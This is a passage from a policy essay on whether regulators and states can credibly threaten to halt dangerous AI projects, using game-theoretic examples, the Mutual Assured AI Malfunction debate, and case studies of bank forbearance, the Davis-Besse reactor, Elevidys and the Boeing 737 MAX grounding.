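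A rule can set minimum shares of computing power for safety research and customers. The dates under such a rule stay the same however productive the research is, but the level of danger depends on that productivity. If the research achieved nothing, Gan's version of this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer operating dangerous models. The figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the model assumes that the company obeys. It therefore tests only whether an overseer could keep its promises, not whether it would choose to.

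### The case for discretion

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that simple rules, such as a fixed exchange rate, may do worse than discretion because they prevent a response to unforeseen shocks. Suppose the developer in the running example yields two times in three, so that binding cuts the overseer's expected loss from 50 to 30. If one stop in ten happens during an emergency, binding loses this advantage when the emergency adds 600 or more to the overseer's loss from stopping.

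An escape clause for emergencies would help. If it released the overseer in one case out of ten, the developer would still face a 90 percent chance of a stop, three times the chance needed to deter it. But a developer that could foresee an emergency would wait until then to commit its violation, and an overseer that wanted to back down would be tempted to call any difficulty an emergency. Having an outside body decide what counts as an emergency would make both harder.

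Binding is worth considering only for violations that the overseer would otherwise allow. If the stopping cost is 30, the threat to stop is already credible and the overseer loses only 10. A binding device that stopped one compliant project in ten by mistake would add 2.2 to that loss with no benefit.

AI changes quickly, and a test that identifies dangerous models this year may miss them next year. An overseer that waits before binding itself can write a better rule. But the people who depend on the system will have more to lose by then, so they will resist a strict rule more strongly.

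Overseers can avoid much of this problem by making stops automatic only for violations that are easy to verify. It is usually clear whether a developer skipped a required test or refused to admit inspectors, so an automatic stop for either would seldom halt a compliant project. Deciding how dangerous a tested model is requires judgment, so an overseer has more reason to keep its discretion there.

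## Smaller, reversible and uncertain stops

An overseer that can't commit itself to a costly stop can threaten something it would be more willing to do. It can order a partial stop, prepare so that a full stop does less damage, or threaten a chance of a stop rather than a certain one.

### Dividing the threat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, which should resolve most cases. If a company doesn't comply, the regulator moves up to warnings, then penalties, and finally suspending or revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with only one drastic sanction can seldom use it, and that companies know this.

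They also think a severe sanction at the top makes persuasion at the base more effective, but only if companies believe the regulator would use it. If a developer expects the overseer to go no higher than one level below the top, only the lower sanctions deter it, so those must be harsh enough to do so.

Schelling made a similar point about foreign aid in 1956. Ending all aid would be so painful for both sides that the recipient may not take the threat seriously. But the donor can cut aid a little each time the recipient misuses some of it. If the recipient doubts this at first, a few small cuts may convince it without much damage. The donor also has more reason to make the early cuts, since they teach the recipient what to expect later.

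Small penalties suit violations made in small steps. In the earlier example, the overseer let every step pass because a stop cost 60 and undoing one step prevented an expected harm of only 16. If it could withdraw the model from only the users the developer had just added, at a cost of 10, it would do so every time.

People also have to be able to see each cut. In 1950 the US agency running the Marshall Plan announced that countries with sound policies would get more aid and others less. But it hadn't set the base amounts, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling reports that this made the plan implausible. An overseer that threatens to slow a developer's approvals has the same problem unless everyone knows how long approvals usually take.

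A penalty can also grow over time. Schelling observes that shutting off the utilities removes tenants more easily than threatening to evict them by force. An overseer could similarly withdraw a model from another tenth of its users every week until the developer complies. The overseer would act first, while the damage was small, and the developer would then decide how far it went. The schedule also sets deadlines. Slantchev (2014) notes in *National Security Strategy* that a demand to undo something needs a deadline, because the other side can otherwise stall until it has finished. Ten weeks is too slow, however, if one bad week could cause a disaster.

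### What each side loses

Shrinking a stop doesn't necessarily make it credible. In the running example, the overseer loses 60 from a full stop and prevents an expected harm of 40, so stopping leaves it 20 worse off. If everything shrinks in proportion, the overseer loses 18 from stopping 30 percent of the project and prevents an expected harm of 12, which still leaves it 6 worse off. The developer loses 30 from this partial stop, which just cancels its gain from proceeding. If the stop were any smaller, the developer would accept the loss and proceed.

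Still, an overseer can overcome a disadvantage of 6 more easily than one of 20. A public pledge would be enough if breaking it made the overseer worse off by slightly more than 6.

The overseer does better still with measures that make the developer lose much more than the overseer does, because a penalty must take more than 30 from the developer to deter it. The figures for the last two measures in this table are invented.

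| Measure after a violation | Cost to overseer | Expected harm prevented | Overseer's total loss | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | +30 |
| Full stop | 60 | 40 | 70 | −70 |
| Stop 30 percent of the project | 18 | 12 | 56 | 0 |
| Ban on new customers | 6 | 8 | 48 | −10 |
| Ban on use by government agencies | 25 | 5 | 70 | +15 |

The ban on new customers is credible, because the overseer loses less by imposing it than by doing nothing. It also makes the violation unprofitable. New customers don't depend on the system yet, so turning them away disrupts little, but the developer's investors may be counting on them for growth. The ban on government use is not credible, because it deprives the overseer of its own tools. It also leaves the developer with half its gain, so the violation remains profitable.

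Schelling points out that a threat to smash another driver's old car with your own new car can work if the other driver believes it. But an overseer that can choose among several measures has no reason to pick the one that would seriously harm itself.

### Preparing fallbacks

An overseer can also make a full stop less disruptive by having firms prepare for one. British regulators already require financial firms to identify their important services, set a limit on how much disruption each can tolerate, and show that they could stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes that firms include their AI systems in this planning. A regulator could then make a stop order one of the conditions that firms prepare for.

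Shelby calls a use of AI substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort. It is degradable if the firm could fall back on a reduced service, such as human staff or older rule-based software. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback, so losing the AI means losing the service.

Suppose the overseer's stopping cost of 60 consists of 20 from substitutable uses, 30 from degradable ones and 10 from irreducible ones. With good preparation, switching suppliers might reduce the 20 to 4, and manual work might reduce the 30 to 10. The total would then be 24, well below the 40 at which the threat to stop becomes credible.

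But these savings exist only if the fallbacks work. Shelby describes a firm that replaces its rule-based software for monitoring payments with an AI model and then scraps the old software. The firm's plans may still list a fallback, but it no longer has one. A firm that keeps a call centre as a backup for its chatbot may gradually cut the staff until too few remain to handle the calls if the chatbot is stopped. If the manual fallbacks in the example didn't work, the stopping cost would be 44 and the threat would fail. Shelby therefore wants firms to practise using their fallbacks and to pay for the people and skills needed to run them.

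Going back to human staff has an advantage over switching to a new supplier, because it doesn't move the danger to another model. A hurried switch may also do damage that nobody notices at first. Shelby warns that an AI system can keep answering on time while its answers get worse, so a service that stays online after a stop may still be harmed.

Many firms also rely on the same few AI suppliers. A stop would affect them all at once, and they might all be planning to use the same replacement or hire the same temporary staff. A regulator that collects every firm's plans can spot this overlap, which no firm can see from its own plans. Shelby's examples are stylised, so they show where to look for savings but not how large the savings would be.

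### Shutting down and restarting

How an overseer stops a system also affects how much damage the stop does. Perez contrasts the escalator and its stop button with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. In a chemical plant, turning off the cooling before the reaction has ended could cause the accident the operators wanted to prevent. Stopping an AI agent that moves money between accounts could also do damage if the agent had taken money from one account but not yet paid it into the other. A safer sequence would be to block new tasks, finish or reverse the current ones, hand the work to people, and only then cut off the agent's access.

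The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems in a safe state. Perez notes that such requirements rarely define a safe state. None of the forty governance instruments in Perez's survey fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it, or when the system may run again.

Published restart conditions would make stops less harmful to both sides. Customers could judge how long they would need their fallbacks, and the developer would know which repairs would end the stop. The conditions would also make a mistaken stop easier to reverse, so the overseer would risk less by acting on incomplete evidence. A fixed restart date would be worse, because the developer could wait for it instead of making repairs. The overseer could instead promise to check each repair within, say, ten days, so that its own delays didn't prolong the stop.

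An overseer could also restore access in stages, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Some theoretical work supports exchanging concessions gradually. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Sonin, 2008) models an aggressor that threatens war to extract payments when neither side can make binding promises. In the model, a continuous stream of payments keeps the peace better than a lump sum. Similarly, an overseer that restores all access at once gives up its leverage over any repairs the developer has promised but not yet made.

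### Pausing to learn more

A short pause can be worthwhile even when a permanent stop isn't, if the overseer uses it to find out how dangerous the project is. In the running example, an unsafe project carries a 5 percent risk. Suppose this is an average, with four in five such projects carrying a 1 percent risk and the fifth carrying a 21 percent risk. A week of testing would show which kind this project is, and the overseer would lose 5 by pausing.

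Without a pause, the overseer allows the project and expects to lose 50. If it pauses, it allows the project when the risk turns out to be 1 percent, with an expected loss of 10, and stops it when the risk turns out to be 21 percent, losing 102. Its average loss is then 33.4, including the loss from the pause itself, so it would choose to pause even without a commitment device.

If the test never raises a false alarm, the pause is worthwhile as long as the test detects more than about 23 percent of the dangerous projects. But the pause only helps if the overseer is willing to act on the result. If the overseer's stopping cost had risen above 168, it would allow even the project with a 21 percent risk, so no test result could change its decision.

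A pause for testing also deters dangerous projects more than safer ones. Suppose the pause reduces the developer's payoff by 8. A developer that knows its project carries a 1 percent risk still has a net gain of 22 from proceeding. One that knows the risk is 21 percent expects a permanent stop and complies. As in the inspection game, however, some dangerous projects would still go ahead.

### Threatening a chance of a stop

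If an overseer can't divide a stop or sufficiently limit the harm to itself, it can still reduce the size of the threat by making the stop uncertain. The textbook chapter *Brinkmanship* explains this method using the Cuban Missile Crisis, the usual example. The threatener arranges in advance for defiance to create a risk of an outcome that is bad for both sides, and gives up some control over whether that outcome happens.

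Schelling illustrated this with a story, retold in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, about two mountaineers arguing at the edge of a crevasse. They are roped together, so neither can believably threaten to jump. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would pull both down, and the other may give in to end the danger.

In the running example, a just over 30 percent chance of a stop is enough to deter the developer. If the developer proceeds anyway, the overseer loses 70 if the stop happens and 50 if it doesn't, an average of about 56. If the developer yields, the overseer loses 10. The threat is better than doing nothing if the probability that the developer yields is above about 13 percent, compared with 33 percent when the stop was certain.

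More generally, let q be the chance of a stop after defiance and y the probability that the developer yields. The overseer expects to lose

10y + (50 + 20q)(1 − y),

which is less than 50 when q is below 2y / (1 − y). If y is 20 percent, the overseer can accept any q up to 50 percent, so a chance between 30 and 50 percent both deters an ordinary developer and is worth the risk. If y is 10 percent, perhaps because many developers can't afford to comply, q has to be below 22 percent, which is too low to deter anyone.

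An uncertain threat can have only a small advantage over a certain one. In Slantchev's main example, even a weak opponent backs down only if the chance of war is above 80 percent. The defender can use a certain threat if it thinks the opponent is at most 80 percent likely to be tough, and an uncertain threat raises this limit only to 83 percent. An uncertain threat helps more in the running example because a much smaller chance is enough to make the other side back down.

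### Making the chance believable

A threat that a stop might happen is credible only if someone else decides whether it does, or if events move beyond the overseer's control. If an overseer announces a 30 percent chance of a stop but still makes the decision itself, the developer will expect it to back down.

The overseer could irrevocably refer violations to an independent panel whose decisions are hard to predict. If the panel met monthly and had a one-in-six chance of ordering a stop at each meeting, the total chance of a stop after two meetings would be 31 percent, and the developer could end the risk by complying between meetings. A public lottery would make the chance easier to calculate, but a court might object to punishing only one of two companies that had committed the same violation.

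The two sides may disagree about the chance. If the developer thinks the chance is 20 percent when it is really 30, the developer proceeds, and the overseer expects to lose 56 instead of 50. Slantchev adds that the opponent may be unable to back down, or may back down too late to prevent the outcome. Both sides can also pass the point of no return without noticing. An overseer therefore has to be able to cancel the danger as soon as the developer complies, but not before.

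The Cuban crisis shows how hard it is to keep such a risk at the intended level. According to *Brinkmanship*, neither side's forces acted as cautiously as their leaders wanted. The Soviet leadership twice drafted orders that would have let its commander in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion, but cancelled them both times before sending them. The Americans didn't know how close the Soviet leadership was to a decision, so they couldn't have calculated the risk.

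### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that tries to dominate others by building superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect rivals to sabotage the project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Each state oversees its rivals' projects and develops its own.

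The argument has four main steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals could not rely on that state's assurances.
3. Large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage.
4. Rivals would therefore rather disable such a project than let it succeed, and a state that foresees this has reason not to attempt it.

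If step 4 is right, the rivals are giving a warning in Schelling's sense rather than making a threat. The harm H is so large that a small risk would justify a stop. The proposal also resembles the enforcement pyramid, since states would start with limited interference and escalate only if the rival continued. It involves some brinkmanship too, because nobody could be sure where the escalation would end.

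One objection is that sabotage may not prevent much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers could usually recover from an attack and continue. In the strategy exercises its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both continued at a slower pace. These few games aren't evidence about real governments, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI development without permanently halting it.

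Sabotage on a larger scale might be too dangerous to threaten. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If so, stopping the other country's projects this way could lead to nuclear war.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose rivals sabotage it. If the developer in the running example lost as much by complying as it does from a stop, even a certain stop would not deter it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that states can aim their threats at especially dangerous methods, above all AI research that runs without human involvement. A rival could then comply by choosing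 safer methods. This answers the objection only if the rival thinks it can keep up without the dangerous methods.

States also have to know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States mistakes Chinese chip purchases for a race to superintelligence when China is only building a national cloud service. A state could also underestimate a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with its R1 model, which relied on better algorithms and needed less computing power than leading American models. Inspections would reduce such mistakes, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

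Critics including Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also object that there is no clear line that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without one. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where the limit is. But the collapse of the American power grid would be obvious, whereas a state can automate its AI research gradually. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor. That would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

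The two camps disagree most directly about whether states should protect their AI projects from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid defences that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr would combine such defences with mutual promises not to attack. Good defences would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they could also make milder forms of interference ineffective. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A state that wanted to stop a rival's project would then have only a very dangerous way to do it.

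Mazarr thinks states could tolerate this because superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when a rival must act or lose everything. But Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed such a moment was near might attack anyway.

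## What banks, reactors, medicines and sanctions show

Regulators and governments outside AI have often had to decide whether to order a stop that would hurt them too. Their record is useful for testing the theory, but counting how often they ordered a stop is a poor way to interpret it.

### Why counting stops misleads

The number of projects a regulator has stopped is a poor measure of whether its threat is credible, because developers who believe the threat are less likely to violate its conditions. Imagine two regulators that each oversee 100 projects. Developers believe the first regulator's threat, so only 5 projects violate its conditions, and it stops 4 of them. Developers don't believe the second's, so 50 projects violate its conditions, and it also stops 4. Both regulators have stopped four projects, but the first stopped 80 percent of violators and the second 8 percent. A regulator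 that has never stopped a project might have deterred every violation or failed to act on any.

Knowing the number of violations would help. But regulators often discover violations only by inspecting, and a regulator that wants to avoid ordering a stop has a reason not to inspect.

Counting threats instead of stops creates a different error, because overseers choose whom to threaten. Suppose complying would be easy for 20 developers out of 100 and ruinous for the rest. If an overseer threatens only those 20 and 18 comply, its success rate is 90 percent, but that rate doesn't show what would happen if it threatened the other 80.

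Developers that defy a believable threat are unusual too. They may be nearly bankrupt or have misunderstood the threat. The stops that happen therefore come disproportionately from the hardest cases, and a poor success rate among them doesn't show that threats are useless. Case studies are also biased, because people tend to investigate a regulator's hesitation when something has gone wrong and seldom when waiting turned out fine.

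### Sanctions threatened and sanctions imposed

Researchers who study economic sanctions have struggled with this problem for decades. The best-known collection of cases, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, consists mostly of sanctions that governments imposed. Its 2007 edition rates about a third of 204 episodes as at least partly successful. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that such figures make economic pressure look weaker than it is. A country that would lose more from sanctions than from giving in has reason to give in when threatened, and sanctions that are never imposed are mostly missing from the data. Drezner found that many attempts at coercion ended at the threat stage, and that these produced larger concessions than imposed sanctions did.

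Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and colleagues built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset to include threats that were never carried out. The 2014 version covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. For each case, coders recorded whether the dispute ended before or after sanctions began, and whether the target gave in, the sender gave in, the two sides settled or neither moved. They also rated the sender's own economic losses as minor, major or severe. Those ratings are the closest measure in these data to an overseer's losses from stopping a project.

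TIES reduces the first error more than the second. It includes successful threats, but governments chose whom to threaten, so its success rates partly reflect how well they chose. It also misses threats that stayed private, because the coders worked from public sources.

Whether targets believe a threat seems to depend partly on how the country making it has recently acted. Timothy Peterson found in 2013 that targets of American threats were more likely to give in if the United States had recently imposed sanctions on another country that resisted, and less likely if it had recently backed down. This fits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that giving in to one opponent makes others bolder.

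The effect of sanctions is uncertain, as is the effect of stopping an AI project, because a sanctioned country can often buy from someone else, much as an AI customer can switch to a rival's model. But a large economy that stops trading with a small one seldom gives up anything its own hospitals or ministries rely on, so sanctions offer few examples of a government threatening to shut down something it depends on itself.

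### Banks that supervisors leave open

Bank supervisors face that situation more often. When a bank becomes insolvent, the government can take it over or revoke its licence, but it may then have to pay depositors, find a buyer and explain why it didn't act sooner. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) model a supervisor that weighs the fiscal cost and the reputational and political damage of acting early against the risk of wider financial distress later. Economists call it forbearance when the conditions for using a power are met but the supervisor doesn't use it.

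Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, tested whether governments are less likely to act against failing banks when acting would be more costly. They followed the ten largest commercial banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks, and other institutions acquired 32. The study also covers the banks that governments left alone, so its evidence isn't limited to cases where they intervened.

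The study estimates the rate at which governments took over or closed banks that had survived until then, allowing for each bank's own capital and income and for the possibility that another bank would buy a weak one first. The rate was about 15 to 40 percent higher when the country's other banks were fairly healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when they were fairly weak (at the 25th). This suggests that governments did not look only at the bank in question.

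A bad economy can't easily explain this, since it should weaken all the banks and lead to more takeovers, not fewer. The result also held when Brown and Dinç allowed for growth, inflation, banking crises and loans from the International Monetary Fund. The effect was stronger for larger banks and in countries with larger budget deficits, which suggests that governments delayed partly because they couldn't afford the clean-up. Governments were also less likely to act in the second half of an electoral cycle. Brown and Dinç found no evidence that governments held back because other banks had lent to the failing one, or because they feared that a takeover would reveal bad news about the rest.

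The banks that governments eventually took over or closed were losing 1.9 percent of their assets a year on average, while the survivors were earning 1.7 percent. Brown and Dinç infer that these banks had been losing money for several years before governments intervened, unless nearly all of the losses came in the final year.

Strict supervision could also explain this pattern, because a strict supervisor might both keep most banks healthy and close the weak ones promptly, even if the cost of acting made no difference. The study controls for creditors' rights and deposit insurance, but it doesn't describe a measure of how strict each supervisor was. It also leaves out milder actions, such as limiting a bank's business, because reliable data on them don't exist. The dependence on budget deficits is harder to explain by strictness, so cost probably accounts for at least part of the effect.

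Governments also made their stops less disruptive by taking over the bank and keeping it running, which they did in 34 of the 40 cases. The owners and managers lost control, but depositors could still get their money. This would work for an AI project whose managers were the problem, but a dangerous model would still be dangerous if a new owner kept it running.

### Why banks might fail together

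Banks may be weak at the same time partly because of their own choices. In the model in *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007), healthy banks can buy the failed ones when only a few fail. When many fail at once, there are too few healthy buyers, and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of the failed banks. Banks foresee this, so they have a reason to make the same investments, so that if they fail, they fail together. The regulator's policy is therefore time-inconsistent, because it would have preferred to rule out the rescues in advance. In the model, small banks have a stronger incentive than large ones to copy other banks' investments. Brown and Dinç couldn't check this, because they studied only the largest banks in each country.

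AI developers could have a similar incentive. Suppose four companies sell similar models, and one of them skips a required test. Its customers can move to the other three, so the overseer would lose only 30 by stopping it and would prevent an expected harm of 40. The overseer therefore stops it. If all four skip the test, the customers of each have no alternative, and the overseer would lose 60 by stopping any one of them, so it lets all four continue. A company considering skipping the test would therefore want its rivals to skip it too, because the overseer would then be less likely to stop it.

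*Let the Worst One Fail*, a paper on bank rescues, accepts that a government can't credibly refuse to support the banking system in a crisis, but points out that the government can choose which banks to support. If it helps the best performers and closes or merges the worst, each bank has a reason not to be among the worst. An overseer could likewise stop only the least safe of the four AI projects, at a cost of 30, and leave the other three to serve the customers. This works only if the overseer can rank the projects, and it achieves little if the other three are nearly as dangerous as the one stopped.

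### Rules that require early intervention

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US supervisors let many insolvent lenders stay open and gamble on recovery. Congress passed a law in 1991 to limit this kind of forbearance. It sorts banks into categories by their capital and requires harsher measures as capital falls. Once a bank's tangible equity is 2 percent of its assets or less, the regulator generally has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless it documents why another course would be better.

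The results were disappointing in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Congress's auditors reported in 2011 that every bank that had failed since 2008 after going through this process for lack of capital had still caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Capital is a late signal of trouble because a bank can put off recognising bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it collapsed in March 2023. The rule may still have helped, since losses might have been larger if supervisors had been free to wait longer.

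Intervening earlier is not always better. *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?* warns that closing weak banks too readily could cause a collapse that waiting would have avoided. It accepts occasional forbearance where regulation is sophisticated, but argues for less discretion in developing countries, where information is worse and officials' interests are more likely to differ from the public's. AI regulation arguably has both weaknesses now, even in rich countries. It also lacks an agreed measure comparable to a bank's capital, so a statute that copied the 90-day rule would have no equally reliable trigger.

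### The reactor at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came close to ordering a reactor to shut down. Operators of other reactors had found cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack went all the way round a nozzle, a control rod could be ejected and the reactor would then lose cooling water. In August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 most vulnerable reactors either to shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December or to explain why they could safely wait.

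By late November, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was the only one that had not agreed to a date the NRC accepted. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled at the end of March. All six reactors of the same make had cracks. On 21 November NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft order requiring a shutdown by the end of the year.

*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), an inquiry by the NRC's inspector general, describes what happened next. About six days after the draft went up, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about it and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and have an operator ready to respond to an accident.

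NRC staff met to discuss the offer on 28 November. Three of them voted to go ahead with the order. The manager running the meeting then asked whether anyone thought a nozzle failure or other serious event was likely before 16 February. Nobody did, and the agency accepted the later date.

When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor, it found cracked nozzles, as expected. It also found, unexpectedly, that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a pineapple through the six-inch steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, still kept the cooling water in. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. The plant stayed shut for two years.

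The inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay at Davis-Besse largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. The commissioners rejected this. In their reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, the agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), wrote that the staff had allowed the delay only after agreeing unanimously that it raised no significant safety concern about the nozzles. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the inspector general's finding. The NRC had kept no minutes of its meeting about the delay and didn't write down its reasons until a year later.

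Staff acknowledged that they had considered the expense to plant owners, both when they chose the December deadline and when they extended it. Cost therefore probably influenced the date, but this doesn't show that anyone knowingly accepted a serious danger to save money.

Most of this cost did not fall on the NRC, but the agency had adopted a goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the industry, so it gave some weight to FirstEnergy's losses. Counting a developer's losses can make an overseer's threat to stop a project less credible. Suppose stopping an unsafe project costs the overseer 30 and prevents an expected harm of 40, so it would order the stop. If it also counts a fifth of the developer's loss of 70, its cost rises to 44 and it would let the project continue.

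A senior NRC official told the inspector general that litigation was so burdensome that the agency tried to make sure in advance that it would win. Many staff members were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation, although the law allowed the NRC to act if it merely lacked reasonable assurance of safety. GAO pointed out that nobody could prove there was a leak without first shutting down the reactor. Meserve denied that the agency required absolute proof.

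FirstEnergy apparently believed the threat. Its president said he had told the NRC, shortly before the draft order went to the commissioners, that no order was necessary and a telephone call would be enough. The NRC official in charge confirmed that the company had offered to shut down voluntarily. The main doubt about the order was therefore inside the agency.

This also shows that we can learn little from counting formal stops. GAO reports that the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, in 1987, after inspectors found control room staff asleep. If a telephone call was usually enough, there could equally have been so few orders because companies obeyed the agency or because it rarely made the call.

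**How the risk estimate affected the decision.** By the NRC's later account, waiting seven weeks added about 1 chance in 200,000 of damage to the reactor core, but that estimate left out corrosion. At that risk, an early shutdown costing, say, $20 million would have been worthwhile only if core damage would cost more than $4 trillion, so waiting looks reasonable even for a cautious regulator. If the true chance was 1 in 1,000, the threshold would have been $20 billion.

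GAO's consultants thought the staff should have expected corrosion, because researchers and French reactor operators already knew about it. GAO added that even the flawed estimate, about 1 in 18,500 a year, exceeded the 1 in 100,000 at which the NRC generally refuses changes to a plant. The NRC (2004) called this claim factually incorrect and disputed the figure. Meserve also objected to judging the staff by damage they didn't know about, and they had predicted the cracks correctly. Still, the case shows that stopping early can have a benefit that no estimate includes, because an inspection for one problem may reveal another.

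Stopping a reactor removes its danger, since no rival can quickly copy it and run it elsewhere. Reactors also have to shut down regularly to refuel, so a regulator can often wait to act until the plant is due to be offline anyway. AI systems have no such pauses unless someone creates them, for example by requiring a review whenever a company replaces a model.

### A request to stop shipping Elevidys

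Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients receive it once, and doctors cannot remove it from the body afterward. In June 2025 its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying it to patients who could no longer walk, after two of them died of liver failure. A third person died in a trial of a related Sarepta treatment.

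On 18 July (PPMD, 2025), the US Food and Drug Administration asked Sarepta to stop all shipments voluntarily. In the same announcement, the FDA suspended Sarepta's trials for another form of muscular dystrophy and revoked a designation that could have eased the development of its future therapies. Sarepta refused to stop shipments, saying that it saw no new safety problem in patients who could walk and would keep supplying them. It repeated this the next day in a letter to patients' families (Sarepta, 2025).

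Sarepta changed its mind within three days, announcing on 21 July that it would temporarily pause all US shipments of Elevidys from the end of 22 July (Sarepta, 2025). BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reported that the company mentioned its need for a good working relationship with the regulator.

The pause was short. On 28 July the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk (Sarepta, 2025). Investigators had concluded that the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). Shipments to other patients remained on hold, and in November the FDA limited the therapy's approval to patients who could walk.

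The FDA faced angry families and risked harming patients who had few other treatments and whose muscles would not recover while they waited. Vinay Prasad, the official responsible for gene therapies, left the agency at the end of July amid criticism of the decision and returned in August. Such pressure might well make a regulator hesitate, and it may be why the FDA began with a request instead of an order.

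Sarepta's refusal looks like a developer testing whether a regulator would carry out its threat, but the company may instead have thought that the FDA was wrong about the medical evidence, or that a mere request carried no penalty. Its reversal is easier to explain. Sarepta needed the FDA's cooperation on the therapy's label, its suspended trials and every future product, and that cooperation was probably worth more to it than a few days of sales. The other measures the FDA took that day hurt Sarepta without depriving any current Elevidys patient of treatment, so they were the kind of penalty a regulator can impose with little sacrifice.

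When the FDA lifted the pause, it had new information about the death in Brazil, and it kept the restriction on the patients at greatest risk, so it did not simply back down. But because the pause lasted less than a week, the case is weak evidence that the agency would have kept the therapy off the market for months.

A drug company needs its regulator's permission repeatedly, so it takes even the regulator's informal requests seriously. Most AI developers can release their next model without anyone's permission. To have its requests taken as seriously, an AI regulator would need to control something else that developers regularly want.

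The case is also unusual because it is public. If Sarepta had agreed at once, there would have been no refusal for anyone to report, and the episode might have looked like the company's own precaution. The same would have been true if FirstEnergy had agreed to a request made by telephone.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a very costly stop in 2019, but later than other regulators did. A Boeing 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, the agency estimated that without a repair, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

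A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded its fleet the next day, and the European Union and many other countries followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it still had no basis to ground the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did, and kept it grounded until November 2020. Boeing estimated its losses at around $20 billion.

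Foreign regulators may have made it easier for the FAA to ground the aircraft, but the fact that they had already grounded most of them wouldn't explain this on its own. It reduced the disruption an American order would cause, but also the number of crashes the order could prevent. In the running example, if other countries have already stopped two thirds of an unsafe project, the overseer loses 20 instead of 60 by stopping the rest, but prevents an expected harm of only about 13 instead of 40, so it still allows the project.

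Their action helps if part of the cost doesn't depend on the number of aircraft. Suppose 30 of the 60 comes from cancelled flights and 30 from the damage to a national manufacturer's reputation when its home regulator declares its product unsafe. Once most of the world has grounded the aircraft, most of that damage has been done. Grounding the remaining aircraft then costs only 10 and prevents a harm of 13, so the overseer orders it. A regulator that acts last also faces more blame if there is another crash.

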